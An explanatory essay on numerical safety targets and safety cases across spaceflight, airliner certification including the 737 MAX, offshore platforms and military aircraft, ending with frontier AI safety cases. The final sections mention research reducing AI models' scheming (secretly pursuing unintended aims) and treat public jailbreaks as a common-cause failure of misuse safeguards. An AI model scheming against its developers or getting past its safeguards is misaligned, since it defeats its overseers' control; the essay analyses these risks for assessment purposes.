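When NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it required that the average estimate of the chance of losing the crew be no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. This limit was a third of the Shuttle's final figure, though the new spacecraft would stay in orbit many times longer.

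Small pieces of debris and natural meteoroids were the main source of risk because a capsule docked for seven months is exposed to them the whole time. A hole in its heat shield may not matter until the crew comes home, so designers who think mostly about launch could easily underrate the danger. With a risk model, they can compare the benefit of another layer of shielding with that of another backup thruster, and estimate how much it would help to inspect the capsule before it leaves the station. The requirement was useful here because engineers can measure the hazard. They know roughly how much debris there is, and can fire pellets at samples of shielding to see what gets through.

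The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) that NASA had no consistent approach to assessing whether the contractors met the requirement. The auditors warned that NASA might therefore fail to record how much risk to the crew it was accepting. A numerical requirement works poorly as an acceptance test when different offices assess it in different ways.

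Before SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, NASA estimated the risk of losing the crew at 1 in 276, against a requirement of 1 in 270. The difference is about 1 in 12,000, far smaller than any reasonable uncertainty in the estimate. Counting flights could not show that the requirement was met either, because it would take about 800 missions without a loss to support 1 in 270 with 95% confidence.

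NASA estimated the risk for Boeing's Starliner capsule at about 1 in 295, which was also better than the requirement. Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, helium leaked from the propulsion system and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters stopped working. The crew docked safely after controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA later brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

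Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal in the thrusters swell and restrict the flow of propellant. The thrusters sat close together in enclosed housings that grew hotter than engineers had predicted. As at Warsaw, the design relied on a false assumption about operating conditions. Some thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022.

NASA published its findings in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification (testing that shows a design can work in the conditions it will meet), poor leadership and a breakdown of trust between the people involved. They also criticised NASA's light oversight of the contract, which had left the agency knowing too little about Boeing's systems to certify them with confidence. Although NASA had bought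 a service and specified the results it wanted, it still needed to know enough about the thrusters to judge whether Boeing's evidence showed they would achieve those results.

### When a number changes a design

The clearest sign that a risk target has influenced engineering is that someone pays for different hardware because an estimate missed the target. The NRC history gives some evidence of this for reactors. Utilities' requirements for the next generation of plants included a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the NRC's benchmark. The utilities called this an investment protection goal, since a melted core ruins its owner even if nobody else is harmed. The Commission praised the goal but refused to make it a requirement. Estimated core damage frequencies for the new designs were at least ten times lower than for operating plants. Other requirements and better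 knowledge contributed to the reduction. The estimates also come from the same kind of model that the designers used, so they do not prove that the plants are ten times safer.

The buyers were well placed to make the number affect the design because they set it before the plants were built, when adding a pump or separating two cooling systems was still fairly cheap. They also had no reason to accept an overly optimistic calculation, since they would bear the loss if it was wrong. The Shuttle's managers already had a vehicle flying and a schedule to keep, and their figure did not require any changes.

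A risk target for the whole system may not address the part that fails. Any estimate of whether Starliner met its target of 1 in 270 had to rest on assumptions about how often a thruster would fail and whether several might fail together. A stricter target would not have corrected those assumptions. It would have been more useful to require engineers to test-fire the thrusters inside their housing, in the pattern and at the temperatures of a real approach to the station, and to redesign the housing if the thrusters lost thrust.

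## From aviation law to aircraft software

Civil aviation applies its risk target to each dangerous failure, not to the whole aircraft, and a chain of documents connects that target to an engineer's work on a single part. The chain starts with 14 CFR 25.1309, a US regulation on airliner systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes acceptable ways to comply in an advisory circular. The circular refers manufacturers to two practices from the engineering society SAE International. The current editions are ARP4754B, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. For software, the circular refers manufacturers to DO-178C, a standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Programmers then write and test code against the requirements that this process produces.

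### From the rule to a severity class

The regulation covers failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it. The current text, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought into force, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. The FAA's advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives an approximate probability for each such phrase.

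| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Nobody can rely on the crew to perform their tasks fully, or a few people are badly hurt | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

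Thrust reversers are an example of how engineers use the table. The A320's designers locked them until touchdown because of the danger of one opening in flight. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, listing what each system does and asking what would happen if it stopped doing it or did it at the wrong time. The manufacturer may either show that the aircraft can keep flying with a reverser open or assume that it cannot, in which case the failure condition is classified as catastrophic.

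The engineers then draw a fault tree, working back from the open reverser to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also work upwards from individual parts, asking how each could fail and what would follow. The probabilities are calculated as if failures were independent, so the engineers separately check for ways the failures could be connected. They examine equipment that shares a compartment, trace the damage a single outside event such as a fire or a burst tyre could do to every system, and look for shared mistakes in design or maintenance. Analyses like these could have revealed the shared cable routes at Browns Ferry.

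Hidden failures need special care. If two locks hold a reverser shut and one breaks silently, the aircraft may fly for months on the other. Where two failures of this kind would be catastrophic, the 2024 rule limits the chance that the hidden one is present to 1 in 1,000. If a lock just meets that limit, the other may fail no more than once in a million flight hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

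Better inspection could reduce the first figure to 1 in 10,000, and the second lock could then be allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours. The designer can therefore choose between a more reliable lock and a better way to detect a broken one.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The target dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that all such failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

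At first they set no figure for a single catastrophic failure condition. But adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved so laborious that they assumed there would be no more than a hundred catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The last of the three numbers has the weakest basis because it is a round number chosen to make the work manageable. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the original total. The FAA also accepts calculated results up to three times the target because failure data are imprecise. The total may still be acceptable, since many conditions will be far below the limit, but nobody is required to calculate it.

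The regulation defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. If 5,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 300 million hours in total. A failure condition with a rate of one per billion hours would then occur 0.3 times on average, which fits the definition reasonably well. A hundred such conditions would together produce about 30 catastrophes. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

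The number is partly a convention, like the NRC's core damage target. It has been useful because it lets the team designing a reverser lock work to a definite limit without knowing how reliable the rudder or the fuel system will be.

### Why the number stops at software

A manufacturer can estimate how often a lock breaks by counting failures of similar locks. Software fails because of mistakes present from the start rather than wear, and only when certain inputs trigger them. Because those inputs vary unpredictably, the failures can appear random, so one could in principle measure the software's failure rate by running it for long enough.

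In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. The FAA's limit is ten times less strict because it applies per hour rather than per ten-hour flight, but a test of ten copies would still take more than 11,000 years. Waiting for one failure would also give only weak statistical evidence.

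Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could learn the answer sooner by tracking how a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one published experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. However, each remaining bug would take longer to appear than the one before it, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

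They also examined redundancy, which works well for hardware. Suppose three teams each write a program that fails on one input in a million, the programs run once a second, and the aircraft follows the majority. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they are not.

There is good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than chance would predict, probably in part because people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. Those programs were fairly unreliable, and a similar test of very reliable ones would again take centuries. Separate versions may well make software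 safer, but nobody can measure by how much at this level of reliability.

The argument is weaker for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method would take about 16 months. Flight controls take in ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that rate would save no time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) also accepts measurement, but concludes that it can justify only relatively modest claims.

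### Assurance levels and objectives

Since testing can't show that software meets the numerical safety target, the FAA asks for "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The amount of work depends on how bad a failure would be. DO-178C assigns each piece of software a level from A to E based on the severity class from the hazard assessment, and the level determines which objectives apply.

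| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | The high-level requirements |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the totals for levels A to D. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that "with independence" means someone other than an item's author must verify it. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, so independent verification accounts for much of its extra rigour. The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D.

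The objectives are conditions on the work and its products, not on the failure rate. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven that concern high-level requirements. The developer must show, for example, that the requirements are accurate, consistent, verifiable, and compatible with the computer that will run the program, and that each traces back to a system requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* notes that the standard also suggests activities for meeting the objectives and describes the evidence that would show they have been met. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), the developer should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

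Suppose the software for a thrust reverser must unlock it only when the left and right landing gear are both compressed and the pilot has selected reverse. A programmer breaks this down into more detailed requirements and writes code for each. Every line of code must trace back to a requirement, and the programmer must remove or justify any line that doesn't.

At level C, the tests must run every line of code, and a single test in which the reverser unlocks might do that. At level B, they must also include a case in which it stays locked. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough for this, one with all the conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

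Software with the same flaw as the A320's logic at Warsaw would pass all four tests, because they only check the code against its requirements. ARP4754B calls for a separate validation step, in which engineers check that the requirements themselves are correct and complete.

### Is a good process evidence of safety?

Nobody has shown that software that satisfies 71 objectives fails less than once in a billion hours. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), evaluators use traceability between requirements and code as a proxy for safety and reliability. This proxy can mislead, because a developer could document a bad requirement perfectly or write excellent software with poor records.

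Defenders of the standard mostly rely on its record. The FAA has kept its probability figures since the Concorde era because, it says, safety in service remains acceptable. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the industry committee that revised the software standard in 2011 aimed to do so "without raising the bar" because it believed the previous edition already balanced effort and confidence well. Defenders can also point out that investigators have not blamed any fatal airliner crash on certified code that departed from its requirements.

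This is real evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If one type of airliner flew 200 million hours without a software-caused crash, that would show with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 67 million hours. The target for a single failure condition is 15 times stricter, and the evidence comes only after passengers have taken the risk. The record also does not separate the effect of the standard from the effects of cautious designers, backup systems and skilled pilots. In October 2008, a Qantas A330's flight control computers mishandled bad data from one unit, and the plane suddenly pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The crew regained control and landed.

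DO-178C's record also depends on what people count as a software failure. If a program faithfully carries out a dangerous requirement, defenders can call the result a design error and not count it against the standard, though the difference would matter little to passengers. The objectives therefore seem best at preventing mistakes that testers can find by comparing a program with its specification. Writing out the reasoning can make the remaining assumptions visible. *DesCert* (2022) does this by arranging the objectives as claims about the requirements, their translation into more detailed requirements, and the finished code.

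### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column too easy to pull back. This was a flying-qualities problem like those NACA had studied. Boeing corrected it with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

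The first version of Boeing's MCAS software worked only in tight turns at high speed. It required both a high angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) and a high g load to activate, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in more extreme manoeuvres.

This class depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice within about a second that the nose was dropping and react within another three, first by pulling back and then by trimming the tail to its former position. If the tail kept moving, they could cut off its electric motor with two switches, following a procedure they already knew. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and conflicting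 speed and altitude alerts.

Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. A slow aircraft approaching a stall does not pull a high g load, so Boeing removed the g-load condition. The tail also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. A high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was now enough to activate MCAS. It could also start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, so repeated activations could move the tail much further than 2.5 degrees.

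Boeing reviewed the change but kept the "major" classification. It considered high speed the worst case and judged repeated activations no worse than one because it expected the pilots to undo each activation. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA that described the change in detail. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but some of the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

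On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cut-off switches and landed safely.

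On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. That crew knew about MCAS and used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not move the tail by hand. They then restored electric power to it.

### Vague rules or skipped steps

In both crashes, MCAS did what its requirements specified, so better tests of the code would not have prevented either one. The explanation must lie in the requirements or in the steps that led to them.

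The rule was specific enough to exclude this design once someone recognised the danger. LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* reproduces the earlier text of 25.1309, which required any failure condition that prevented safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable. That text did not mention single failures, but the FAA's guidance and a separate rule on flight controls did. If Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The "major" class allowed a simpler analysis and made the single sensor look acceptable.

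The guidance was much looser about pilots. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. If a warning is recognisable and the response is not too demanding, analysts may assume that the crew responds correctly. A small change in this assumption can greatly alter the result. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew responds correctly, the fault causes no crashes, but if one crew in 100 does not, it causes a crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate for a catastrophic failure.

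Boeing had evidence that its assumption might be wrong. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had told airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX.

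The failure to repeat the detailed steps was probably the more direct cause. By 2016 the system had more authority, operated during more of the flight and depended on fewer signals, and each change was a reason to test an unwanted activation again. ARP4754 already called for engineers to revisit the hazard assessment when a design changed. But if the new assessment had still assumed that pilots would respond promptly and without confusion, it might have produced a rating of "major" again. Boeing would have had to repeat the assessment and also simulate the whole failure, with every alarm a bad sensor would trigger.

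### What changed afterwards

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. Boeing could have included all three protections in the original design.

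Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Partly in response, the FAA's new circular emphasises that manufacturers must document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that the warning will appear and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In complex cases, it may have to confirm its answers in a simulator. If the crew cannot do what the analysis requires, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

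A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft should at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The FAA also has a policy on how manufacturers submit an outline of new and changed systems when they first apply to amend a design. These clauses address how MCAS changed after its first assessment, but following the circular is voluntary. Which version of the regulation applies to a modified aircraft depends on its certification history and the extent of the change.

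The FAA attributes the 2024 regulation to working groups that began in the 1990s and to four recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, so it was not mainly a response to the 737 MAX. Two of these recommendations, on rudders and jammed controls, followed a 1994 crash of an earlier 737. A third, on worn parts, followed the loss of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in 2000, and the last followed battery fires on the Boeing 787. EASA had adopted some of the working groups' proposals in 2003. The FAA therefore added the explicit ban on catastrophic single failures to 25.1309 long after engineers had accepted the principle, much as the AEC's criteria recorded what its staff already required.

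### Software that learns

Machine learning breaks the chain at a different point. A requirement can specify how far away a neural network must detect a small aeroplane in a camera image. A reviewer can trace that requirement to the network as a whole, but not to any of the millions of numbers set during training, because no requirement explains their individual values.

The usual measures of test coverage also become almost meaningless. Most neural networks perform the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing one image can run every line of code, even if the network gives the wrong answer for the next image.

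*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that developers can satisfy the objectives for level D. This is plausible because level D requires tests against high-level requirements but does not require tracing those requirements to individual lines of code. The argument is of little help for levels A to C, where most of the difficult objectives apply.

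Regulators began with roadmaps, and EASA published its first for AI in 2020 and a second in 2023. They sort systems by their relationship to people: level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them, and level 3 covers advanced automation. EASA expected the first approvals around 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, later said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detector early in 2026 and continue assessing its safety in service. For such projects, EASA uses special conditions, which are rules it writes for a single unusual design.

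EASA's concept papers turned the roadmap into technical objectives. The developer defines the conditions in which a neural network will operate and shows that the training and test data cover them, rather than explaining each number in the network. For a traffic detector, these conditions might include distance, light, weather and the kind of landscape behind the other aircraft. An engineer can then trace a requirement to a set of images and a measured result, but someone still has to identify the combinations of conditions to cover, such as low sun over snow.

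The agency's first formal proposal followed in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist or cooperate with people, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies directly to civil aviation only in limited ways and relies on sector rules, so these proposals matter more to aircraft developers than the Act does.

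The FAA's roadmap, published in 2024, is more cautious. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. This distinction helps engineers because a system that keeps changing has no final version to test. But the roadmap is mostly principles and plans for further work, and a designer could not derive a pass mark from it.

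Industry is supposed to provide much of the missing detail. In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE began work on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The first edition was limited to systems that finish learning before they enter service, but it still missed several planned publication dates. DO-178C could draw on decades of experience with aircraft software, whereas the new standard had no long record of certified learning systems behind it.

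Machine learning also makes developers rely on statistical testing again, with the limits that Butler and Finelli described. About 3,000 independent, representative trials without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 1,000, but a rate below one in a billion is again impractical to demonstrate this way. Developers can restrict the network to tasks where a mistake has minor effects, or put a conventional monitor around it, but then they have to show that the monitor catches the mistakes that matter.

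Many early designs rely on a pilot to do this. Kairós, a Spanish company whose cockpit assistant compares options for the crew, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That may be a good safeguard, but the 737 MAX shows why a developer should test it. The developer would need to give crews convincing but wrong advice in a simulator, at a busy moment with other alarms sounding, and measure how often they reject it in time. EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends to level 3 systems, including operations where the human user may be absent.

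## Safety cases: the builder argues that the system is safe

Under Part 53, an applicant writes the design criteria for its own reactor and has to persuade the NRC that they are sufficient. British regulators have worked in a similar way for decades. They set a goal and ask the builder or operator to argue, in a safety case, that the system meets it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

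Safety cases spread because people lost confidence in checking designs against rules. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that design rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. A company could follow every rule without considering hazards the rules didn't cover.

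### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, the context in which the claim holds, an argument and evidence. A small one for a lift might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If all the ropes break, the car will stop without seriously injuring anyone inside |
| Context | The car carries no more than its rated load, and a mechanic services the lift on schedule |
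| Argument | The governor will trip, its rope will pull the safety gear onto the rails, and the rails will withstand the force. None of these steps depends on the ropes that hold the car, and together they are enough to stop it |
| Evidence | The record of the governor's test, a drop test with a full load, and a calculation of the force on the rail brackets |

The safety case would need an argument as well as the test records. A drop test shows that the car stopped once, on clean rails, when the equipment was new. The builder also has to explain why the car would stop in ten years with oil on the rails. If nobody can explain this, an engineer has to test the gear on oily rails, or the owner has to state in the context that the rails are kept clean and pay someone to clean them.

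The argument resembles van Lamsweerde's tree of goals, with reasons for believing each branch. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

British regulators usually want risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it also has to justify stopping where it did.

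### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, the day shift on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, took a safety valve off one of two pumps for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening the other pump stopped, and the night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, started the first one. Light liquid fuel escaped and exploded. The blast broke through walls that could resist fire but not explosions, and about 20 minutes later a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform burst in the heat. The disaster killed 167 people. Most of them died from smoke in the accommodation block while waiting for a helicopter rescue that never came.

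The Scottish judge Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. Staff on the platform were supposed to use written permits to stop anyone from starting equipment under repair, but they did not follow the system properly. A government inspector had visited the month before the fire and found little wrong, but Cullen judged the visit too superficial to be much of a test of safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, covering how the company managed safety as well as the state of its equipment. The government put this into law in the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992.

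Among other things, operators had to show that people would have a temporary refuge from fire and smoke until they could leave the platform. The HSE expected accidents to destroy the refuge no more than once in 1,000 years on any one platform. To argue that a platform met this target, engineers had to work out which fires could reach the refuge, how hot its walls would get and how quickly smoke would enter. They could then choose the fire protection for the walls and the dampers for the ventilation.

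In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency valves that could shut off the pipelines at the platform. This important change did not depend on safety cases. Piper Alpha had made the need for the valves obvious, and a prescriptive rule was a quicker way to get them.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the year before.

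The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the loss for the government, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped into a compartment beside a fuel tank and touched a duct carrying air hot enough to ignite it. This danger had existed for decades, and the compartment had no fire detector or extinguisher and the crew could not get into it.

The safety case should have revealed it. Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people responsible assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it presented the work as finished. For many of the open hazards, it had recommended only "further work". The ministry's project team did not notice how much was missing.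 QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the case without checking it properly.

The long flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked. Engineers had hurriedly added air-to-air refuelling for the Falklands War of 1982, so the aircraft's earlier service could not show whether refuelling in flight was safe. Like NASA's managers before the Challenger accident, the people who wrote the safety case started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

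Haddon-Cave still wanted the ministry to use safety cases. He recommended making them shorter, involving the people who operate the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would think about danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Leveson, who proposed STPA, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), with the Nimrod among her examples. She argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them and explain away the rest. She said engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe while they can still change the design.

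Defenders of safety cases reply that anyone who needs a regulator's approval has the same motive. The owner of Browns Ferry claimed to have used noncombustible materials throughout the plant, and it made that claim in response to a list of criteria, not in a safety case. A written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. This is a good reply if critics have the time, knowledge and independence to challenge the argument, but the Nimrod's independent adviser did not do that job.

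Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University, changed the method to meet Leveson's objection. In their version, engineers list reasons to doubt each claim and try to eliminate them one by one. For example, a lift governor may have passed its test, but the tester's speed gauge may have been inaccurate, the governor may have rusted since, or its rope could slip. If the engineers can rule out only the first two doubts, everyone can see that the third remains. However, the engineers can still miss hazards they haven't thought of.

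Nobody knows how far safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence, although most practitioners consider them effective. Britain has not had another offshore fire on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect in 1993, but disasters of that size are rare anyway. If they would otherwise happen once in 25 years on average, the chance of having none in 33 years is

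e^(−33/25) ≈ 0.27

So even if safety cases had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance of a record this good. The emergency valves and the transfer of offshore safety to a new regulator may also have helped. The Nimrod is equally weak evidence against safety cases, because we cannot tell from one very bad safety case how often the method fails.

### AI developers take up the method

AI researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier models in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen wrote that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could cause harm. They added that, for very capable systems, a developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers it had good reason to trust.

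Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account could use. The objective was to keep the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer would argue that the model had none of the dangerous capabilities that experts had identified. The evidence would include capability tests, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much better the model might become with improved prompts, tools and further training. If the model improved beyond the allowed margin, the developer would need a new case.

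The sketch was meant only to show the format, with no claim that such a case would be sound, and it is missing a step. Testers' failure to get dangerous help from a model does not give a probability, and nothing in the list of evidence shows how to get from such tests to a figure of 1 in 10 million. Butler and Finelli found a similar gap for flight software. The gap is harder to close for AI because some users will deliberately look for whatever the testers missed.

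Once a model is no longer weak, its developer cannot argue that it is unable to cause harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore describes a second kind of safety case, based on measures that stop people from misusing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may already need this kind of case for cyber risk. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

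Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly start late, by testing a finished model to decide whether it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and update it until they retire the system. They contrast AI testing with aviation, where trust in an aircraft rests partly on test flights without a crash and partly on decisions engineers made while developing it. For an AI model that might help someone build a weapon, such decisions could include what to leave out of the training data.

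The critics also found gaps in the arguments. One published template about cyberattacks goes directly from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack, without explaining why those results are enough. Another proposal has a separate safety case for the first stage of training, although decisions at that stage affect later risks. The critics add that none of the AI safety case work they cite had gone through formal peer review.

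The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They are right about how the method should work, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had access to the same advice.

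Their own example also has gaps. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its evidence comes from training, release and later monitoring. Some of that evidence is research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reduced a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers measured this in scenarios designed to provoke scheming, so it does not show how often the model schemes in ordinary use. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive detailed requirements.

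### A case about misuse

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work through a more complete argument about a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause some large-scale harm, but has safeguards that make this help difficult to get. The top claim is that releasing the assistant with its safeguards does not raise the risk of that harm above a set threshold.

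The developer mainly measures how much work it takes to get dangerous answers from the assistant. To do this, it hires a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and records their effort. It then combines the results with estimates of how many people might attempt the harm, how likely they are to succeed with and without the assistant, and how many would give up when the safeguards slowed them down.

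Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the harm, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the assistant's full help.

| Situation | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 |
| Safeguards make 95% of people give up on the assistant | About 0.06 |
| The same safeguards, but a jailbreak is public for one month | About 0.14 |

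A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. If one person publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can use it, so the safeguards fail against all 1,000 people at once. This is a common-cause failure like those in reactors. In the last row, the month with a public jailbreak contributes more risk than the other eleven months combined.

The developer therefore has to keep measuring the risk after release and respond before it passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume that responding takes one month, but they call the figure an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's own cautious estimate. A real developer could make a better estimate by rehearsing its response.

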